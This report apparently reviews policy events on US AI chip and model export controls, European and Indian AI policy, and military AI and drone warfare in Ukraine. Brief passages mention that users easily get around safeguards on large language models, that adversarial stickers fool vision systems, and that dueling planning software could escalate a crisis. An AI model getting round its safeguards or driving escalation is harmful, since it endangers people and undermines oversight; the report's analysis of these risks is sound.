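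Estevez said the controls covered only the most advanced technology. China was free to modernise its military, he said, but "they just shouldn't be doing it with our stuff." He said the controls were meant to make it harder for China to build large language models that could threaten the United States and its allies. AI could improve an army's targeting and logistics, he said, and the next generation of models would help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

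BIS was issuing rules almost daily that week:

| January 2025 | Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 13th | AI diffusion: limits on AI chip exports worldwide, and a licence requirement for the weights (learned parameters) of some AI models | Abandoned; the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it |
| 14th | Ban on cars with key Chinese or Russian components | Apparently still in force |
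| 15th | Controls on some biotechnology equipment | Apparently still in force |
| 15th | Foundry due diligence: checks by chip factories on their customers | Apparently still in force |

The diffusion rule was the most ambitious. Estevez said a buyer of up to about 1,700 chips, such as a bank building its own server farm, would not need a licence. Larger buyers could use licences, government agreements or a scheme for approved data centres. He hurried the rules out because a new team could lose months learning how to issue them. The diffusion rule left 120 days for changes, and the new administration dropped it in that time.

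Estevez conceded that the controls would not stop China from developing advanced models, and compared himself to someone running down an alley and throwing garbage cans behind him. He acknowledged that BIS had got the 2022 chip limit wrong, partly because hardly anyone on his team had ever made a chip. He said the bureau's budget had been essentially flat since 2010, apart from money for a new office, while its licensing work had at least doubled. He added that staff had to search by hand for the licences given to a company on the Entity List.

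Allen was a friendly interviewer. He cited an industry contact who said that SMIC was making fewer than 20,000 wafers (the discs from which chips are cut) a month for Huawei's chips, and that only 20 percent of the chips worked. He called the equipment bottleneck behind these figures "a phenomenal outcome" and asked whether Estevez agreed. Estevez did, but said he was always hesitant to claim success.

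Allen raised the objection that export controls encourage Chinese self-reliance. Estevez answered that China's drive for self-reliance had "nothing to do with export controls", and Allen helped him by adding that the controls made it harder to achieve. Eleven months later, Allen told the Senate that the controls had increased that drive. He could usefully have asked Estevez about that effect in a follow-up question.

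Allen pressed Estevez harder on BIS's fines, which he said seemed tiny next to the illegal sales behind them. Estevez defended a $300 million settlement with the disk-drive maker Seagate, saying that the law capped fines and that BIS had to consider whether going to court was worth it. Allen also pressed him on whether the United States should link its military protection of allies to their export controls, as it had in the Cold War. Estevez thought the Cold War was a poor model because the Western and Chinese economies are far more intertwined than the Western and Soviet ones were.

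The audience asked tougher questions. Karen Freifeld of Reuters asked how far US policy had failed, given that Huawei seemed to have grown stronger. Estevez said he could not stop Huawei from designing chips or from getting them outside China. Allen added that TSMC, not SMIC, had made the great majority of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, and took this as proof that the equipment controls had weakened SMIC. He did not mention that it is also evidence of a serious enforcement failure, because US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020.

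Another questioner asked whether China could get the same results by running many weaker chips in parallel. Estevez seems to have taken this as a question about a loophole in the licensing process, and Allen, who knows the technology well, did not clarify it. The interview is therefore a good record of how BIS saw its work, but Allen, who was best placed to question the controls rigorously, did not do so.

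### Selling chips to China again

The Trump administration has changed its policy on AI chip exports to China several times. It halted them in April 2025, then three months later allowed NVIDIA to resume selling the H20, a weaker chip designed to meet the US limits, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025, the month of Allen's testimony, Trump said NVIDIA could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in January 2026 BIS agreed to judge applications to export the H200 and similar chips case by case. This was a large concession because the H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, one of the chips the 2022 rules were written to keep out of China.

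That is still the policy in December 2026, but NVIDIA has stopped shipping. BIS had approved exports of 879,868 NVIDIA and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies applied to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approved buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which the Defense Department lists as alleged Chinese military companies. These figures overstate the trade. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries, which run to May 2026, are marked "Approved, not shipped".

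NVIDIA sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October 2026. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said shipments had ended but did not explain why. Beijing had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on US technology, and around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

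Beijing's restrictions support Allen's claim that no American policy would persuade China to give up self-reliance. If China were building a chip industry only because of export bans, it should have welcomed the H200s. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because after four years of controls Beijing also has good reason to think Washington could cut off the supply again.

Washington may well do so. At the December hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, wanted the door to China "slammed shut". The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In March 2026, the Commerce Department drafted rules that would require licences for nearly all AI chip exports worldwide, according to the Korea Economic Institute (2026). The draft rules are close in scope to the diffusion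 rule that the administration had dropped.

### From chips to models

The diffusion rule was also the first to control model weights. A Georgetown student asked Estevez how BIS could enforce this when American AI companies employ so many foreigners, including Chinese citizens. He replied that companies already had their own reasons to keep their weights from leaking.

The government went further on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the administration's June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

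The case for chip controls does not easily extend to models. Controls on models are simpler to enforce, since a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, while BIS cannot recall a smuggled chip. But withdrawing a model also takes it away from American buyers, whom chip controls do not restrict. Export law also gives BIS authority over national security, as Estevez stressed, so it is an awkward way to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell.

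### Europe and India

The Center's events on foreign AI policy dealt with rules for AI itself. In 2025 it hosted Lucilla Sioli, director of the EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Trump administration says binding rules for such models hold back innovation. The EU disagrees, arguing that a single EU law spares companies from following 27 different ones. Kratsios used much the same argument against separate state laws in the United States, so the two sides are closer on whether rules should be uniform than on how strict they should be.

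The Center's forum on 30 January 2026 came shortly before the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Governments disagreed about what such summits are for. The first, in Britain in 2023, concentrated on the dangers of frontier models, and the network of AI safety institutes continued that work. India wanted more attention to economic development and to poorer countries' access to computing power. It had a direct interest in access because the diffusion rule would have left it off the list of 18 close allies that could import American AI chips almost freely.

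## Military AI and autonomous weapons

While Washington uses export controls to slow China's military AI, many guests at the Center's defence events wanted the US military to speed up its own. They often ran three subjects together:

- Software can help people analyse information or make decisions. In a 2024 experiment, for example, military logistics staff used generative AI to plan how to move supplies.
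- A vehicle or weapon can do part of its job autonomously. Shield AI's V-BAT, a surveillance drone, works out its own position over Ukraine without GPS.
- The military has to buy such products and get them to its forces. Ryan Tseng, Shield AI's president, said that changing the flight software can take a year in some US programmes.

Evidence about one of these may not apply to the others. For example, a slow approval process is a good reason to fix the process, but not a reason to let a drone choose its own targets.

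### What officials wanted to field

The May 2023 panel on warfare featured Margie Palmieri, whose office promotes the use of AI across the DOD, and Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. CSIS's programme lists the panel's title and speakers but not their arguments, so two events from March 2024 better show what officials wanted.

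Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer and Captain Xavier Lugo, both from Palmieri's office, spoke at the first, and CSIS published the transcript. Strohmeyer wanted all the military's commands to share live data, so that each could see immediately when another moved its forces. His team tested software for this with its intended users every 90 days, whereas ordinary exercises happen every 12 to 18 months. In the latest experiment, one group planned supply routes with a generative AI tool that showed its sources, and another planned them without it. Strohmeyer said such tools were good at spotting changes in public information, such as a new road, and at writing first drafts. He gave no scores, so it is unclear how much the tool helped.

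Lugo ran Alpha 1, a set of shared services for teams building military AI. It started with data labelling, or marking what each training example contains. Until then, teams had arranged their own labelling with incompatible tools and could not always share the results. Lugo said the shared service put an Army AI project 18 months to two years ahead of schedule.

Alpha 1 also supported Replicator, the DOD's plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous systems. Lugo said Alpha 1 helped with perception, such as recognising an object in a camera image, but left the software that commands the vehicle to the teams building it.

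Jason Brown, a former Air Force colonel who ran the defence business of the software company Applied Intuition, described the obstacles. In 2020 the Air Force kept its logistics and maintenance data in 359 systems, half of them written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. New software also needed an "authority to operate", a security approval that can require paperwork as thick as a phone book and that Brown called one of the biggest blockers. His company would gain from quicker approvals, but Allen said that people in Palmieri's office had made the same complaint.

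### How to tell whether a system is reliable

Matt Turek helped lead the information office at DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research. In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), he said he wanted "AI that we can bet our lives on". The Department of War, as the administration now calls the DOD, published an article on the talk emphasizing AI that makes life-or-death recommendations. Turek thought industry was not ready for that in many cases, and pointed out that users could easily get around the safeguards on large language models.

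In DARPA's most famous demonstration, an AI pilot beat a human fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight. Similar software later flew a modified F-16. Turek, who did not design the programme, suspected that air combat was in some ways an easier problem than driving, because physics limits what an aircraft can do and no child will run out in front of it. Success in air combat is therefore weak evidence of how well a robot would cope in a city.

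He described several ways to make such systems more dependable. One is formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software will stay within certain limits. DARPA applied them to a machine learning system that steers an aircraft away from others, and tested it in a real aircraft. But a proof holds only under the conditions it assumes, and an enemy will try to create different ones. For example, a specially made sticker can make an AI system mistake a tank for a school bus. Another DARPA programme built defences against such tricks.

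Turek said that people whose first experiences with an AI system go well may later trust it too much. He thought finding better ways to evaluate AI was among the field's most important problems.

Brown's company relied heavily on simulation. When a drone fails to recognise something, engineers can create thousands of variations of the situation, retrain the software on them and check the result in the real world. This works for known failures, but the enemy keeps finding new ways to cause them. Brown recalled that the Russians had put tyres on their bombers to confuse computer vision. Testing therefore has to continue for as long as the system is in use. Even cheap drones need it because, as Allen said, a $1,000 drone can crash into a $30 million helicopter.

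For generative AI, Lugo's team also issued a rule that "a human is always accountable". This gives commanders a strong reason to check the software's output, but it does not give them the time or expertise to do so.

### The argument for faster adoption

Alexandr Wang and Tseng made the companies' case in 2025. Wang told Allen that the future was "agentic warfare", in which AI agents take over much of the slow, manual planning. Scale AI was building such a planning system, Thunderforge, with US Indo-Pacific Command and the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the DOD buy commercial technology. Tseng's goal was to put highly intelligent AI on every military vehicle and weapon.

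They argue that AI will matter enormously in war, that China is adopting it quickly, that the Pentagon is needlessly slow, and that an early lead tends to grow. They conclude that the Pentagon should move faster.

The evidence that AI will matter is good but not overwhelming. According to CSIS's transcript, Wang said that AI agents bring far more knowledge to planning than any human and can act almost instantly. But better technology doesn't always change the result. Tseng pointed out that the front lines in Ukraine barely moved even though Ukraine was making over 1.5 million drones a year. Allen objected that Russia had suffered more than a million dead and wounded and that Ukraine had not fallen. Tseng agreed, and said the remaining difficulty was finding the right targets, which his V-BAT does.

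Wang said that China's army had signed over 81 contracts in the previous year with companies, including some that build language models. He also said China had been planning since 2017 or 2018 to "leapfrog" Western defences by investing more in AI. Despite these contracts and plans, the army may not be able to use the AI it wants in battle. For example, Tseng and Allen said that the thousands of drones in China's New Year displays look like a military swarm, but they follow programmed routes and need GPS, which an enemy would jam.

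The claim that the Pentagon is slow has the best support, including Tseng's experience, which he describes in CSIS's transcript. The first drones Shield AI sent to Ukraine failed because of jamming. In 2024 the company tried again with a V-BAT designed to stop using GPS at 200 feet, where the team expected the jamming to start. The drone lost GPS at about two feet and flew 60 kilometres in the wrong direction. The team changed the software within 24 hours. V-BATs have since flown more than 170 missions in Ukraine without GPS. On one mission, a V-BAT located a Russian air defence system worth about $100 million, which the Ukrainians destroyed.

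If the change had taken a year, the drone would have been useless. Moving that fast was reasonable because Ukraine was fighting for survival, and losing a V-BAT costs about $1 million but doesn't kill a pilot. The same speed would be reckless for a crewed jet. Tseng still wanted testing. He said autonomous systems need performance, assurance (being airworthy and secure) and speed, and admitted that fitting all of this into 24 hours would take a lot of work. Some of it may be impossible, since a rare fault may not show up in a day of tests.

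Wang thought that a lead would grow because AI systems improve with use. Whoever deploys them first collects more data, improves them faster and might end up far ahead. But he also said that China's DeepSeek and Qwen models had caught up with American ones using much less computing power, which is hard to reconcile with a lead that keeps growing.

The argument also leaves out how China would respond. If China speeds up because the United States does, both armies could end up with less-tested weapons and neither would be ahead. The premises strongly support quicker approvals and more testing staff, but their support for putting AI on every weapon is much weaker.

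Wang and Tseng would both profit if the DOD took their advice. The National (2025) reported that Scale AI was worth $13.8 billion and that few companies had a comparable mix of defence and commercial business. Scale AI was helping the DOD plan with AI and test it, so it also stood to gain from the extra testing Wang proposed in response to worries about reliability. Shield AI was worth over $5 billion and had DOD contracts, though Tseng said its founders had turned down an early $5 million investment because the investor wanted them to give up defence work. A financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but nobody on stage at either interview argued for going slower.

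### What happened in Ukraine

The Center's drone events help check these claims because most of the speakers studied the war or fought in it, rather than selling products for it. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center described Ukraine's drones and Samuel Bendett, a CSIS associate, described Russia's.

The numbers are enormous. Ukraine made about 800,000 drones in 2023 and 2 million in 2024, Bondar said, and planned up to 5 million for 2025. Bendett estimated that Russia, which began the invasion with about 2,000, used up to 4 million in 2024. But the drones did much less on their own than the phrase "autonomous warfare" suggests:

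| Drone | Price and range | What it can do itself | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drone | $200 to $1,000; 5 to 15 km | With an AI chip, recognise objects and fly the last stretch to a target | Fly it and approve the target |
| Fibre-optic drone | Up to 40 or 50 km, according to manufacturers | Very little | Fly it through a cable |
| V-BAT | About $1 million; 12 hours in the air | Navigate without GPS and locate targets | Strike the targets it finds |
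| Shahed, or Geran | $20,000 to $70,000; up to 1,500 km or more | Fly long distances and, in newer versions, share data with other drones | Steer some newer versions remotely |

Bendett said that even the "swarms" in Russian reports almost always had at least one operator per drone. Armed ground robots, which come closest to the popular idea of a robot soldier, were the least useful because they struggled to shoot accurately while moving.

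The main purpose of AI was to overcome jamming. A drone that can follow a target with its own camera can finish its attack after losing contact with the operator. But Bondar said that AI was "really hard", so engineers found a simpler solution and connected the drone to its operator by a long cable. Russia was the first to use such drones on a large scale. But the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, well beyond the range of these drones, so autonomy could matter more in a war with China.

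The evidence better supports the companies' claims about speed. Bendett said both sides had cut the time to develop and test a new system from years to weeks or, at most, several months. Bondar partly credited Ukraine's government, which stopped trying to lead innovation and made it easier for the army to adopt commercial products. But both armies quickly copied each other's successful designs, so no advantage lasted long. This is further evidence against Wang's idea that the first to deploy will gain a lasting lead.

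Three members of Ukraine's forces gave a more recent account in CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire* (2026). Captain Max Maslii said that Russia was launching more than 5,000 Shaheds a month, compared with none in the first half of 2022. At the prices Bendett gave, that would cost $100 million to $350 million a month. Ukraine cannot afford to shoot them all down with expensive missiles, so it also uses small interceptor drones. Senior Lieutenant Oleksandr Vorobiov said that at a meeting of air defence chiefs about a year earlier, only he had believed such drones could stop Shaheds. His corps had since destroyed up to 9,000 targets in seven months, but only about 700 were Shaheds or similar drones.

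Maslii also said that Russia had upgraded the Shahed with jet engines, antennas that resist jamming, air-to-air missiles and video links to distant operators. The video links give people more control over a drone after launch. According to CSIS, the Center held a separate event on the Shahed's development, *From Shahed to Geran*, on 29 September 2026, with Bondar, Bendett and their colleague Nicole Errera.

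Ukraine was using AI to analyse patterns in Russian attacks, but Vorobiov said people still made the decisions and always should. People's role in those decisions could change. CSIS's *How Drone Innovation Reshapes the Battlefield in Ukraine with Kate Bondar* lists a report by Bondar on Russia's efforts to build a drone industry for "AI-driven autonomy".

### Human judgement, escalation and US policy

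US policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It appears to remain in force in late 2026. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve each target.

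The directive requires realistic testing and a legal review. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The Center covered this area in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), an interview with DOD official Michael Horowitz. The directive is department policy, not law, so the department can change it without Congress.

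The small attack drones in Ukraine would probably not need the extra approvals, because an operator chooses the target. But once a drone loses contact with its operator, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian walks up to the target. Allen compared these drones to heat-seeking missiles, which have the same problem.

The directive covers weapons, so it does not apply to planning software such as Thunderforge, although a flawed plan could lead to far more deaths than a faulty drone. Wang agreed that the military should not give immature AI great power, and he proposed testing it properly. But the main attraction of this software is speed, and faster planning gives officers less time to notice mistakes.

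Neither Wang nor Tseng discussed escalation. Suppose two countries in a crisis both use planning software. One country moves troops as a precaution, and the other's software classifies the move as preparation for an attack and recommends moving troops too. The first country's software then classifies the second country's move the same way. Human planners can also make this mistake, but they take longer, which gives leaders time to call each other. Testing each system separately might not reveal the danger, because both could be working as designed.
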